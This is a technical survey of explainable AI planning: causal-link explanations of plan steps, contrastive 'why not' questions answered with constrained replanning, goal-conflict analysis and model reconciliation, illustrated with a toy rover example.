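Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turned causal links into logical proofs. Their plans combine causal links with the compound tasks and methods of HTN planning, so a step can have two kinds of reason for being there. They write CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) if step *s* supplies fact *p* to step *s*′, and DR(*s*, *m*, *s*′) if the planner introduced *s* by applying method *m* to the compound task *s*′. Two rules pass necessity back from one step to another:

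CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) ∧ Nec(*s*′) ⇒ Nec(*s*)

DR(*s*, *m*, *s*′) ∧ Nec(*s*′) ⇒ Nec(*s*)

Two further rules stop the regress. A step is necessary if it produces a goal fact, or if it belongs to the tasks the planner received at the start. An explanation of step *s* is a proof of Nec(*s*).

One example is a plan for sending a photograph from a smartphone, where the step to explain is opening the album. Opening the album lets the user select a picture, which they must do before they can press "send by e-mail". Pressing that button is part of sending the picture, the task the user asked for. The proof that the step is needed uses two causal links and then one decomposition.

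Because the proof can mix the two kinds of reason, it can also move to a higher level. A compound task inherits any link that crosses its boundary, so "display picture" supplies the selected picture to "send picture", and the explanation can leave out the buttons. Choosing a recipient supplies a fact that only another step inside "send picture" uses, so the higher-level explanation omits that link. Facts can also be too detailed. Saying that the user sends a picture in order to have it attached to an e-mail would be correct but odd. If the domain model defines "picture transferred" as attached and e-mailed, or printed and faxed, the explanation can give "picture transferred" as the purpose.

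Users also ask why one step comes before another. The reason is often, but not always, a causal link. The rover must warm its arm before driving to the crater, even though nothing warm-arm produces is a precondition of the drive, because warm-arm requires "rover at ridge" and driving off would make that false. Seegebarth and colleagues therefore also record the orderings that a planner adds only to protect a causal link.

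Bercher, Biundo and colleagues (2014), in *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, built the method into an assistant for connecting a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. The assistant gives one instruction at a time, and the user can ask at any point why a step is there. Such questions are especially likely after a repair. If a cable turns out to be broken, the new plan may route the signal through adapters, which looks needlessly complicated to someone who doesn't know about the fault. (In a trial with 59 people, explanations did not make users more confident that they had connected everything correctly.)

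### Cutting an explanation to a readable length

Finding an explanation for a step is easy, since every chain of links leads to the goal or to one of the original tasks, but there can be very many of them. Seegebarth and colleagues gave their program two seconds for each of the 47 steps, primitive and compound, behind one smartphone plan. It found between 1 and 8,147 explanations per step, averaging 961, and for ten steps it ran out of time before finding them all. The number can grow exponentially with a step's distance from the goal, so the earliest steps of a plan tend to have the most.

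The 2012 program had no rule for choosing among these chains. Later work that Chakraborti and colleagues survey minimises the content of an explanation, but the shortest chain is not always the best one. The two chains for the rover's first drive can't be ranked by length, because each has three links. A better test here is whether the step was the only way to achieve the effect given in the chain. The rover could have driven to the crater from the base, but it could not have warmed its arm there.

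Seegebarth and colleagues suggest several other criteria, such as preferring steps that the user already knows and steps that matter most to the mission. They also suggest leaving out links that the user can fill in. An explanation with missing links is no longer strictly a proof, so the program should keep the full chain and show it on request. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) makes such requests part of the design. The user first receives a summary argument for the plan and can then challenge its premises about particular actions, states and goals.

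### Putting the explanation into words

A chain of PDDL facts is not yet something that most people can read. The simplest remedy is a template. In the version of the home-theatre assistant that Bercher, Höller and colleagues describe in *User-Centered Planning*, each causal link becomes "This provides that …, needed to …", and the domain model's author supplies a phrase for every action and fact. For the rover, the result would be:

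> The rover drives to the ridge because it must be there to warm the arm. The arm must be warm to take the sample, which the rover needs to achieve the goal.

The text is stiff, but every sentence corresponds to a link. The assistant leaves some proof steps out of the text. In one explanation of why the user should plug in an audio cable, the proof applies six rules but the text has three sentences, because the other three rules only lift links to compound tasks. The wording is also independent of the reasoning, and Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation* software translates the same kind of proof into English or German.

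Describing a whole plan involves further choices. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, let people vary a mobile robot's account of its route in three ways: abstraction determines whether the account uses map coordinates or corridors and rooms, specificity how much detail it contains, and locality whether it covers the whole route or only one part. Canal, Krivić and colleagues (2022) extended this scheme to planning in general with *PlanVerb*. Once the modeller has tagged the actions and facts in the domain model with suitable words, the program can describe a plan and the causal connections between its actions, and shorten the description by merging actions that involve the same objects.

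Merging works well for ten consecutive drives along one corridor. Merging the rover's two drives into "the rover drives from the base to the crater" would be a mistake, because it would hide the detour the operator is asking about. A sensible safeguard is never to merge steps when a step between them uses something the first one produced.

If the plan leaves the order of some steps open, the program also has to choose an order in which to present them. Bercher and colleagues propose three ways to choose in *User-Centered Planning*. The program can group steps that involve the same objects, such as all the connections to one amplifier. It can also keep the producer and consumer of each causal link close together, or group steps that come from the same compound task. All three depend on how the domain model is written. For example, if its actions have no parameters, there are no shared objects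 to group by. When a user asks about an order that the program chose only for readability, it should tell them that the steps could be done the other way round.

How much detail an explanation needs depends on the reader. NOAH, an early hierarchical planner described in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, used its levels of planning to instruct people according to their competence. An experienced technician might get the instruction "connect the player to the amplifier", while a beginner might get a separate instruction for each plug.

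Diagrams and pictures sometimes explain a plan better than text. A timeline with a bar for each action makes overlaps and idle periods obvious, but does not show why any action is there. A graph of causal links shows the reasons, but becomes hard to read once a plan has dozens of steps, so it helps to display only the links that lead from the step in question to the goal. The home-theatre assistant accompanies its instructions with pictures of the devices, with the relevant ports highlighted.

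Language models can write more natural prose than templates, but they can also add reasons that are not in the plan. For example, a model might add the plausible claim that the ridge offers a better view of the crater. To prevent this, the program should compute the links and select the chain before calling the language model, which should only rephrase the selected chain. If the model has to mark each clause with the number of the link it expresses, a simple program can check for missing links and unmarked clauses. This check cannot detect a clause that misstates its link, so the template version should remain available beside the model's version.

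### What a causal chain leaves open

In these proofs, Seegebarth and colleagues call a step "necessary" if removing it would make the plan invalid, even if other valid plans don't contain that step. Of the rover's four steps, only warm-arm and sample occur in every valid plan. Bercher and colleagues point out that deciding whether a step must be in every solution is in general as hard as planning.

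Even the weaker meaning can fail when a program recovers the links afterwards. Suppose the rover warms its arm twice in a row. The backward search links "arm warm" to the second warming, which gives that step a chain to the goal even though the plan would work without it. Kambhampati and Kedar note that their procedure finds only one of possibly many explanations. A search for the earliest producer would have linked "arm warm" to the first warming instead.

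A chain also inherits any mistake in the domain model. *A Theory of Plan Modification* (Kambhampati, 1990) describes the validation structure as an explanation of why the plan is correct according to the planner's knowledge of the domain. If the real arm cools on the way to the crater, the record still contains the link from warm-arm to sample, but the explanation based on it is false.

A chain also doesn't show that a step was a good choice. The plan of cost 9 starts with a needless trip to the crater. That trip puts the rover at the crater, where the drive to the ridge starts, and the drive to the ridge makes the warming possible. Every step has a chain to the goal, and removing any one of them would make the plan invalid. The operator would get a correct explanation of each step, even though the plan's cost is 50% higher than it should be. To discover the waste, she would have to compare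 the plan with one that goes to the ridge first.

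## Answering why the plan does one thing and not another

People who question a plan often have an alternative in mind, even if they don't mention it. "Why does the rover drive to the ridge?" could mean "why not straight to the crater?" or "why not stay at the base and use the lamp?" Both are contrastive questions of the form "why A rather than B?", and researchers call B the foil. The right answer depends on the foil. An operator who expected the rover to use the lamp needs to hear that the lamp is broken. A colleague who already knows that, but expected the rover to go straight to the crater, needs an explanation of the route.

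Krarup and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked him why he robbed banks, he said it was because the money was there. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

*Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni's 2017 roadmap for the field, singled out the question "Why did you do A rather than B?" *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes the roadmap's way of answering it, which is to force B into the plan at the point in question and let the planner complete the plan from there. The new plan may rejoin the old one after a few steps or take a completely different course to the goal. Either way, the user can compare the costs of the two plans.

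The questions that Krarup and colleagues collected suggest that people often ask for such comparisons. Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 151 as contrastive. But about half of those 151 only asked why the plan used some action, and the researchers inferred the foil "rather than not using it". The participants also knew the domain model, which affects what people ask. When engineers introduced planning to automate drilling, users first asked mainly about the model, then about particular actions once they trusted the model.

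### Forcing the alternative into the plan

Krarup et al. turn each contrastive question into a constraint, add it to the planning task, and solve the restricted task with the same planner. They distinguish seven types of question, shown here with examples from the toy rover. The last three examples use the version with durations, in which sampling starts at 6.02 minutes.

| Question | Times asked | Constraint on the new plan | Rover example | Best result |
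|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is A used? | 75 | A never occurs | no drive from base to ridge | cost 9 |
| Why A in this state, rather than B? | 35 | same plan up to that state, then B | start with the drive from base to crater | cost 9 |
| Why is A not used? | 17 | A occurs at some point | include the drive from base to crater | cost 9 |
| Why is A before B? | 10 | A can occur only after B | warm-arm only after the drive from ridge to crater | cost 10 |
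| Why is A outside this time window? | 6 | A can occur only inside it | sample only between minutes 8 and 12 | rover waits about 2 minutes |
| Why is A at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 | A occurs, and only before or after a set time | sample at least half a minute earlier | rover sets off sooner |
| Why is A not used in this time window? | 2 | A occurs at least once inside it | warm-arm within the first 2 minutes | no plan |

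Most of the constraints need only a few extra facts. To force an action into the plan, the program adds an effect that records that the action has happened, and then makes this record part of the goal. If the operator asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to the crater, the drive action becomes:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (at ?from)
  :effect       (and (not (at ?from)) (at ?to)
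                     (done-drive ?from ?to)
                     (increase (total-cost) (distance ?from ?to))))
```

The goal becomes `(and (sample-taken) (done-drive base crater))`. To forbid an action, the program adds a fact such as "drive from base to ridge not done" to both the initial state and the goal, and makes that drive delete it. No action can restore the fact, so a plan that includes the drive can never reach the goal. To restrict an action to a time window, the program makes it require a fact that is true only between two given times.

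To replace an action in a particular state, the program keeps the plan up to that state, applies the foil and makes the result the initial state of a new task. If other actions are still running at that moment, their remaining effects become events at fixed times in the new task. The resulting plan may be less efficient than one made from scratch, because the planner chose the early actions to prepare for different steps.

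The extra facts never make an action easier to apply, so any plan for the restricted task is also valid for the original task once the program restores the actions' original names. Krarup et al. still use VAL to check each new plan against the original task, which guards against mistakes in the translation. People responsible for a costly or dangerous operation can thus get explanations from the planner and domain model they already trust. Finally, the program displays the two plans side by side and marks the actions added, removed or rescheduled.

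For the rover, the comparison shows that driving straight to the crater, as the operator suggested, is possible but raises the plan's cost from 6 to 9. The comparison doesn't explain the increase, but the operator can find the reason by reading the new plan, in which the rover drives from the crater to the ridge to warm its arm and then back again. A program could also point out the reason by tracing the new plan's causal links.

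Sometimes the restricted task has no plan, which can also be informative. In an example from Krarup et al., two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves. The user asks why Tom prepares a shelf instead of picking up the pallet beside him. If Tom picked up the pallet, both robots would be carrying pallets, and neither could prepare a shelf to put them on. Tasks with no plan need further methods of explanation, since telling the user that a task is impossible does not explain why.

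### Follow-up questions

Users often have another question after seeing the first alternative plan. The program can add the new constraint to the previous ones, and the user can also return to any earlier task and add a different constraint. The restricted tasks therefore form a tree with the original task at its root.

Suppose the operator has asked for the direct drive and has seen the plan that goes to the crater, the ridge and the crater again. A conversation could continue like this:

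| Constraints so far | Best plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| include the drive from base to crater | base, crater, ridge, warm arm, crater, sample | 9 |
| also forbid the drive from crater to ridge | base, ridge, warm arm, base, crater, sample | 9 |
| also forbid the drive from base to ridge | none | – |

After three questions, she knows she can't avoid the ridge by rearranging the route. She didn't mention the arm in any of them, but the answers lead her to it.

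Follow-up questions also let users ask about things for which the program has no question type. For example, a user may think that a pallet takes too long to get from one shelf to another. None of the seven constraints limits the time between two actions, but the user can bring the actions closer together with a series of time windows. In principle, enough constraints can single out any valid plan. In a test with random questions, Krarup et al. added up to twelve constraints to each of 30 tasks. With all twelve, the planner could still solve 20 of the tasks within five minutes. When it failed, the cause was usually one particularly awkward constraint rather than a gradual increase in difficulty.

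### When the comparison misleads

An added constraint can rule plans out but cannot create new ones, so it can never lower the least possible cost. But many planners return a good plan without guaranteeing that it is optimal. Let *c*\* be the least cost for the original task and *c*\*ᵩ the least cost under the constraint. If the two plans exceed these costs by *e* and *e*′, the user sees a difference of

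(*c*\*ᵩ − *c*\*) + (*e*′ − *e*).

Only the first bracket measures how much the user's suggestion adds to the plan's cost. A suboptimal planner might answer the question about the direct drive with a plan that goes to the crater, back to base, to the ridge and then to the crater again, at a cost of 12. The operator would conclude that her suggestion adds 6 to the cost, when it adds only 3.

The planner's original plan can also be the worse one. If the planner had first proposed the plan of cost 9, the operator could have asked why the rover doesn't go to the ridge first and received the plan of cost 6. Any lower-cost alternative proves that the original plan was not optimal. Krarup and colleagues found many such cases when they asked a planner 840 random questions about plans for 12 benchmark tasks. In the most extreme case, the constraint added by a question shortened a plan of about 256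 time units by 85. Because the questions were random, a user who has spotted something odd in a plan may do even better.

The planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 restricted tasks. A timeout does not prove that the user's suggestion is impossible, so an interface that reports it as "no plan exists" is misleading. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) describes a tool for systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change. The tool repeatedly revises the restricted task, using bisection, to find the best alternative that the planner can supply. Sarwar also uses a separate reachability analysis, limited to a bounded search, to try to prove that no plan exists.

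A plan can also satisfy a constraint without testing the user's idea. Suppose the operator asks why the rover doesn't drive from the crater to the ridge. The lowest-cost plan that includes this drive has a cost of 8, and it only adds the drive to the end of the original plan, after sampling. She probably meant a plan in which the drive is useful, and the lowest-cost plan of that kind has a cost of 9. Cashmore et al. show the same problem in the warehouse, where Tom picks up the pallet as requested and immediately puts it down again.

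Krarup et al. can require the forced action to contribute to the goal. Their method adds a marked copy of each fact that the forced action produces. Any action that uses a marked fact also produces marked facts, and at least one goal fact has to end up marked. In the rover example, this rules out the pointless last drive, because the drive comes too late to contribute to the sample. But a plan can still satisfy the requirement with a needless loop. In one of their warehouse examples, Tom prepares the shelf the user asked about, puts a pallet on it and picks the pallet up again. Each of the three actions is necessary given the other two, but the plan would still work if all three were removed.

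Even an optimal alternative may be unrepresentative. The two plans of cost 9 in the follow-up example both include the direct drive, and a planner may return either. An operator who sees only the first may think the problem with her idea is having to visit the crater twice. If she sees only the second, she may think the problem is having to return to base. Neither problem occurs in every plan with the direct drive, but all such plans visit the ridge.

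### Conflicts between goals

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, explain a plan by finding what all the alternatives have in common. They object to answers based on a single alternative because that alternative may differ from the original plan in ways unrelated to the question. Their method uses plan properties, which are yes-or-no features of a plan, such as "takes the sample" or "ends at the base". One property entails another if every plan with the first also has the second. The answer to "why doesn't the plan have property *p*?" is then a list of unwelcome properties that *p* entails.

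They apply this to oversubscription planning, in which the budget is too small to achieve every goal. Some goals may be compulsory and the rest optional. People often can't say in advance how much each optional goal is worth to them, so they need to see which goals rule out which others before they choose.

Suppose that the rover's operators have three optional goals: to take the sample, to photograph the ridge and to have the rover back at base at the end. Taking the photograph costs 1 and requires the rover to be at the ridge. If each unit of cost uses one unit of energy, the least energy for each combination is:

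| Goals | Least energy |
|---|---|
| return | 0 |
| photo | 3 |
| photo, return | 5 |
| sample | 6 |
| sample, photo | 7 |
| sample, return | 9 |
| sample, photo, return | 10 |

With 9 units, the rover can achieve any two of the goals but not all three. With 8 units, it cannot achieve both the sample and return goals, even without the photo.

A minimal unsolvable goal subset is a set of goals that no plan within the budget can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. With a budget of 9 units, the only such set is {sample, photo, return}. With 8 units, it is {sample, return}. The larger set is still unachievable with 8 units, but it is no longer minimal, because the two goals left after dropping the photo still can't be achieved together.

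Minimality keeps irrelevant goals out of the answer. Suppose the current plan takes the sample and the photo, and an operator asks why the rover doesn't return. With 9 units, the answer is that she would have to give up either the sample or the photo; with 8 units, it is that she would have to give up the sample. She can learn from the second answer that giving up the photo instead would not help. She could not be sure of this from seeing one alternative plan that includes neither the sample nor the photo.

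These sets are enough to answer every question of this kind. A set of goals *X* excludes a set *Y* exactly when no plan achieves all the goals in *X* ∪ *Y*, and every unachievable set contains at least one minimal unachievable set. A single conflict therefore answers several questions. For example, the conflict at 9 units explains why a plan lacks the sample, the photo or the return, whichever is missing.

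Users also want to know how to resolve the conflicts. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal correction as a set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable, where removing only part of the set would not.

| Energy | Minimal unsolvable goal subsets | Minimal corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | {sample, photo, return} | {sample}, {photo}, {return} |
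| 7 or 8 | {sample, return} | {sample}, {return} |
| 6 | {sample, photo}, {sample, return} | {sample}, {photo, return} |
| 5 | {sample} | {sample} |

Each minimal correction drops at least one goal from every conflict, and restoring any of the dropped goals would bring back a conflict. With 6 units, for instance, dropping the sample resolves both conflicts. If the operators want to keep the sample, they must drop the other two goals. A program given all the conflicts can work out all the corrections without calling the planner again.

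Goals can also describe what happens during the plan, not just its final state. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives an example in which two trucks with limited fuel deliver packages. Its eleven properties include using the same truck for two packages, avoiding a certain road and delivering one package before another. The program turns each property into an ordinary goal fact by adding facts that track what has happened so far. One of the example's ten minimal unsolvable subsets pairs avoiding the road between the café and the packing station with using the same truck for packages 0 and 2. If a user asks why the plan doesn't avoid the road, the answer is that these two packages could then not share a truck. The requirement to deliver package 0 before package 1 appears in none of the ten subsets, so the user can add it to any achievable selection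 of properties without giving up another.

### Finding all the conflicts

Eifler and colleagues find the conflicts by searching through sets of goals and calling a planner to test whether each set is achievable. The search can run in either direction. Systematic weakening starts with all the optional goals:

1. Test the full set. If it is achievable, there are no conflicts.
2. If a set is unachievable, test every set that results from removing one goal.
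3. Continue from each unachievable set in the same way, and leave the achievable ones alone.
4. Report every unachievable set that becomes achievable whichever goal is removed.

With 8 units of energy, the rover's full set of goals fails, and so does one of the three pairs, {sample, return}. Each goal in that pair also belongs to a pair that passes, so each is achievable on its own and {sample, return} is a minimal conflict. Systematic weakening finds this in four tests. Systematic strengthening, which starts with no optional goals and adds them one at a time to the sets that pass, takes seven. Weakening works better when most of the goals are compatible, and strengthening works better when only a few goals are enough to cause a conflict.

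The difficulty is that, in the worst case, the number of planner calls grows exponentially with the number of goals. Three goals have only 8 subsets, but 19 have 524,288. There may also be many conflicts to report. If the budget allowed any 8 of 19 goals but never 9, each of the 92,378 sets of nine goals would be a minimal unsolvable subset. Fouilhé et al. devised a task of this size, scheduling a family's afternoon, which has 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. These are too many for a person to read, though a computer can store them.

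A specific question needs less computation and has a shorter answer. If someone asks about one goal, the program can make that goal compulsory and search only the subsets of the others, which halves the number of subsets. If the question is about a particular plan, the answer needs only the conflicts between the goals in the question and goals the plan already achieves.

Most of the planner calls explore the same states and differ only in which goals they test. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, gives two ways to avoid this repetition. The first computes all the states reachable within the budget, stores them in a compact data structure called a binary decision diagram, and tests each set of goals against it. The second runs a single search that records the largest sets of goals achieved so far and abandons any state from which it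 can prove that nothing new is achievable. For the rover with 8 units, the largest achievable sets are {sample, photo} and {photo, return}. The goal missing from each set, return for the first and sample for the second, is a minimal correction, and the conflicts follow from the corrections.

Both methods are much faster than repeated planner calls. On 1,600 tasks with richer plan properties and a budget equal to the cost of the best known plan, the earlier method found all the conflicts in 901 tasks, and the decision-diagram method found them all in 1,533. Ordinary competition tasks were harder. With a budget of three-quarters of the best known cost, the new methods completed at most 745 of 1,517 tasks, compared with 522 for the old ones.

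### Choosing between the two methods

Some questions suit either method. "Why not drive straight to the crater?" can be answered by forcing the drive into the plan or by adding it to the list of plan properties. Forcing it produces a plan that uses 9 units of energy instead of 6. The property analysis shows that, with a budget of 8 units, no plan can include both the direct drive and the sample. The energy comparison is more useful to an operator who can obtain more energy. The property analysis is more useful to one with a fixed budget, because she needs to know what she would lose.

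| | Forced alternative | Conflicts between properties |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What would a plan with my suggestion look like, and what would it cost? | What must every plan with my suggestion give up? |
| Answer | one plan | sets of goals or other properties |
| Computation | usually one more planning run per question | up to exponentially many tests, or one exhaustive search |
| What the user supplies | an action to add, remove, replace or move | a list of properties that matter, and a budget |
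| Main risk | the plan is poor or unrepresentative | an important property is missing from the list |

In the experiment by Krarup and colleagues, the median increase in planning time was below four seconds for every task, so computing a forced alternative is usually quick enough for a conversation. Conflict analysis may take much longer, but a program that does it in advance can answer later questions almost immediately. Adding a property or changing the budget makes at least part of that analysis outdated.

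The analysis can find conflicts only among the properties on the list. Suppose the rover has 9 units of energy and nobody has listed the photo. The program then reports no conflict between taking the sample and returning to base. This is correct, but a scientist who was counting on the photo will be disappointed. Eifler and Hoffmann let users add properties when they see from a plan that they forgot something. Users who know the relevant logic can write formulas, and others can fill in templates prepared by an expert, such as "the road between … and … is used with truck …".

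The two kinds of answer also differ in how far a validator can check them. VAL can check an alternative plan like any other plan. For a conflict, a validator can check plans that achieve each smaller set of goals, which shows that the conflict is minimal if it exists. But it cannot confirm that the whole set is unachievable, because that is a claim about every possible plan. If a program treats a planner's timeout as proof of impossibility, it will report conflicts that don't exist.

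A sensible combination is to find the conflicts first, let the user choose which goals to give up, and then show a plan for the remaining goals. Questions about particular steps of that plan can then be answered with the forced-alternative method.

### Asking in ordinary language

Both methods require the user to select a question type and its contents from a menu. The framework by Fouilhé and colleagues lets people type questions about conflicts in their own words. The user works in rounds, choosing each time which goals the next plan must achieve. Language models handle the wording, while the planner and the conflict analysis determine what is achievable.

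| Part | Carried out by | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Fast Downward | finds a plan for the chosen goals |
| Explanation service | conflict-finding algorithms | computes minimal unsolvable subsets and corrections |
| Question suggester | language model | offers one to three questions to ask next |
| Question translator | language model | identifies the question type and the goals it concerns |
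| Goal translator | language model | turns a newly described goal into a logical formula |
| Explanation translator | language model | puts the computed sets into words |

The framework recognises six types of question, which came from interviews with future users at a manufacturing company. If the chosen goals are incompatible, the user can ask why, or how to make them compatible. If a plan exists, the user can ask why it misses certain goals, what would happen if those goals were compulsory, whether they are possible and how to achieve them.

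Suppose the rover has 9 units of energy, the plan is to take the sample and the photo, and an operator types "Can't it come home afterwards?"

1. The question translator matches "come home" to the return goal and classifies the question as "can this goal be satisfied?"
2. The interface restates the question as the program has understood it.
3. The explanation service selects the conflicts that contain only the return and goals the plan already achieves. The only one is {sample, photo, return}.
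4. It removes the goal in the question, which leaves {sample, photo}.
5. The explanation translator replies that the rover can't return if it is to take both the sample and the photo.

In general, for a set *Q* of goals in the question and a set *T* of goals that the plan achieves, the service computes

{ *C* ∖ *Q* : *C* is a minimal unsolvable goal subset and *C* ⊆ *T* ∪ *Q* }

and keeps only the smallest sets, those that contain no other set in the collection. If there are none, the plan can take in the new goals without losing any that it already achieves. If one of them is the empty set, the new goals are impossible even by themselves. The "why not", "what if" and "can" questions all use this result and differ only in the wording of the answer. "How" questions use the corrections instead. For the rover, the service would offer to drop the sample or the photo.

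Fouilhé et al. assume that a person who asks a "can" question doesn't want to give up any goal that the current plan achieves. The basic answer to the operator's question is therefore "no", which could mislead the operator, because the rover could return if it skipped the photo. To reduce this risk, the explanation translator receives the corrections as well as the conflicts so that it can mention this option, though whether it does depends on the language model.

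The question translator answers general queries itself, such as what the user can ask, and passes requests for clarification to the explanation translator, which works from the earlier results, so neither kind of message reaches the explanation service. If a question mentions an unfamiliar goal, the goal translator first writes a formula for it. Computing the conflicts between goals was too slow for a live conversation, so Fouilhé et al. fixed the list of goals for their experiment with 131 people and computed all the conflicts beforehand.

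They also checked 100 of the participants' questions by hand and found that the question translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Most of the errors were in routing. The translator sometimes asked for a needless clarification, and sometimes treated a question that needed a new computation as a follow-up. The second error is more serious because the reply then relies on results for a different question. All the language-model parts ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, so current models would probably make fewer such errors.

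Fouilhé et al. did not measure how accurately the explanation translator summarises the conflicts. An interface can make the translator's errors easier to notice by showing the computed sets next to the text. The goal translator's accuracy is also unknown, because they switched it off for the experiment, and its mistakes can be hard to detect. For example, it might turn "the rover comes home" into a formula that requires the rover to be at the base at some point in the plan. Every plan satisfies this formula because the rover starts at the base. The explanation service would correctly find no conflict, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the rover can come home with both the sample and the photo on 9 units of energy, when it needs 10. She could catch the error if the interface restated her goal as "the rover is at the base at some point" and she noticed the difference.

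## Explaining a plan to someone who pictures the task differently

Forcing an alternative into a plan and listing the conflicts between goals both rely on the planner's domain model, so an operator with a different model in mind may find the answers baffling. Suppose she asks why the rover doesn't warm its arm at the base and gets the answer that no plan can include that step. The answer is true, but it doesn't help her if she doesn't know that warming the arm takes sunlight.

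Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describe explanations that ignore the listener's beliefs as a soliloquy. They propose model reconciliation instead, in which a program explains a plan by correcting the user model (the domain model and initial state that the person believes to be true). The program stops once the plan is optimal in the corrected model, even if some mistaken beliefs remain.

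### The planner's model and the user's

Suppose the operator has three mistaken beliefs about the toy rover.

| Subject | Planner's model | Operator's model | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm-arm | needs a sunlit place | works anywhere | sunlight |
| lamp-warm | needs no cable | needs a cable, which is missing | cable |
| initial state | the lamp is broken | the lamp works | lamp |

In her model, the rover could warm its arm at the base, drive straight to the crater and take the sample, at a cost of 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. The planner's route over the ridge costs 6 in both models, so it looks wasteful to her.

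To compare two models, Chakraborti et al. write each one as a set Γ(*M*) of short statements, such as "warm-arm has the precondition sunlit" or "the initial state contains lamp works". Let *M*ᴿ be the planner's model and *M*ᴴ the user model. An explanation may add statements from Γ(*M*ᴿ) ∖ Γ(*M*ᴴ) and remove statements in Γ(*M*ᴴ) ∖ Γ(*M*ᴿ). The sunlight correction adds a statement, while the cable and lamp corrections each remove one. If *M*′ is the user model after these changes, the explanation of a plan *π* is complete when

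*C*(*π*, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′).

The left side is the cost of *π* in the corrected model, or infinity if *π* is invalid there. The right side is the lowest cost of any valid plan in that model. Every change brings the user model closer to the planner's, so the definition excludes changes that the planner's model contradicts.

The user model is only the planner's estimate of what the person believes. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) write in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head".

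### How much to correct

With three possible corrections, a program can choose among eight combinations.

| Corrections given | Least cost in the operator's model | Does the plan of cost 6 look optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | no |
| sunlight | 6 | yes |
| cable | 5 | no |
| lamp | 5 | no |
| sunlight, cable | 5 | no |
| sunlight, lamp | 6 | yes |
| cable, lamp | 5 | no |
| sunlight, cable, lamp | 6 | yes |

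The full patch (Chakraborti and colleagues call it a model patch explanation) lists every correction, three in this case. It always works for an optimal plan because it makes the two models identical. But real models can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the plan, and a long list of corrections is hard to take in.

A minimally complete explanation is a smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the user model. Here it is the sunlight correction alone. Once the operator knows about the sunlight, she concludes that the rover has to visit the ridge, because she thinks the lamp has no cable and so can't be used. She is right that the lamp is no use, but for the wrong reason, and the explanation depends on her mistake. If a colleague later mentions that the lamp needs no cable, she will expect the rover to warm its arm with the lamp at the base, for a total cost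 of 5, and the plan will look wrong to her again even though everything she has heard is true.

A minimally monotonic explanation is a smallest set of corrections after which the plan stays optimal whatever further corrections the user receives. For the operator, it consists of the sunlight and lamp corrections. The plan will then look right to her whether or not she ever learns the truth about the cable. The extra correction is probably worth giving to someone who works with the rover every day, but less so to a visitor who asks one question.

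What Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan patch corrects only the user's beliefs about actions that occur in the plan. It would give the operator the sunlight correction, because the plan contains warm-arm but not lamp-warm, and that happens to be enough for her. It would fail for a colleague who shares her other two mistakes but knows that the lamp needs no cable. After hearing about the sunlight, he would wonder why the rover doesn't use the lamp. Running VAL on the plan in both models and comparing the results has the same weakness, because VAL checks only the plan it is given.

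A longer explanation of a plan does not always include the shorter one. Fetch, a mobile robot, must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to answer her. But if she then learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will think the plan lacks a crouching step. Chakraborti and colleagues give a monotonic explanation, which stays valid when further corrections are added. It consists of two corrections, that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso, and leaves out the original one. A program that gave the short explanation first and then this one would give all three corrections. It could have given only two by following the short explanation with the fact that tucking lowers the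 torso, because that pair is also monotonic.

### Searching for the corrections

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program of Chakraborti and colleagues searches through models in much the same way as a planner searches through states:

1. Start from the user model, with no corrections.
2. Take the untested model with the fewest corrections and compute the least cost of a plan in it.
3. If the plan to be explained is valid there and has that cost, report the corrections and stop.
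4. Otherwise, make a new model for each correction not yet applied, and return to step 2.

The program tests smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, so the first set that works is a smallest explanation. Among sets of equal size, it first tries corrections to actions in the planner's plan or in the plan the user currently expects. The operator expects the rover to use warm-arm, so the program tries the sunlight correction first and finishes after testing two models.

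The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts instead from the planner's model, puts the user's mistakes back in, and looks for the largest set that can safely be left uncorrected. In the operator's case, putting back either the sunlight mistake or the lamp mistake alone makes the plan look suboptimal, but putting back only the cable mistake does not. Any larger set would include the sunlight or lamp mistake, so the search ends there and the explanation corrects those two.

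This rules out the model with the cable and lamp mistakes because, although the plan looks optimal in that model, it would look suboptimal once the operator learned about the cable. In four Blocksworld tasks with ten mistakes each, this shortcut reduced the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

For their main experiment, Chakraborti and colleagues took four tasks from each of three benchmark domains and made user models by deleting random preconditions and effects from the planner's model.

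| Domain | Full patch | Minimally monotonic | Minimally complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 10 corrections | 3–5 corrections, 305–1,101 s | 2–3 corrections, 12–127 s |
| Rover | 10 corrections | 1–2 corrections, 2,018–3,801 s | 1–2 corrections, 13–105 s |
| Logistics | 5 corrections | 4–5 corrections, 9–14 s | 4–5 corrections, 71–100 s |

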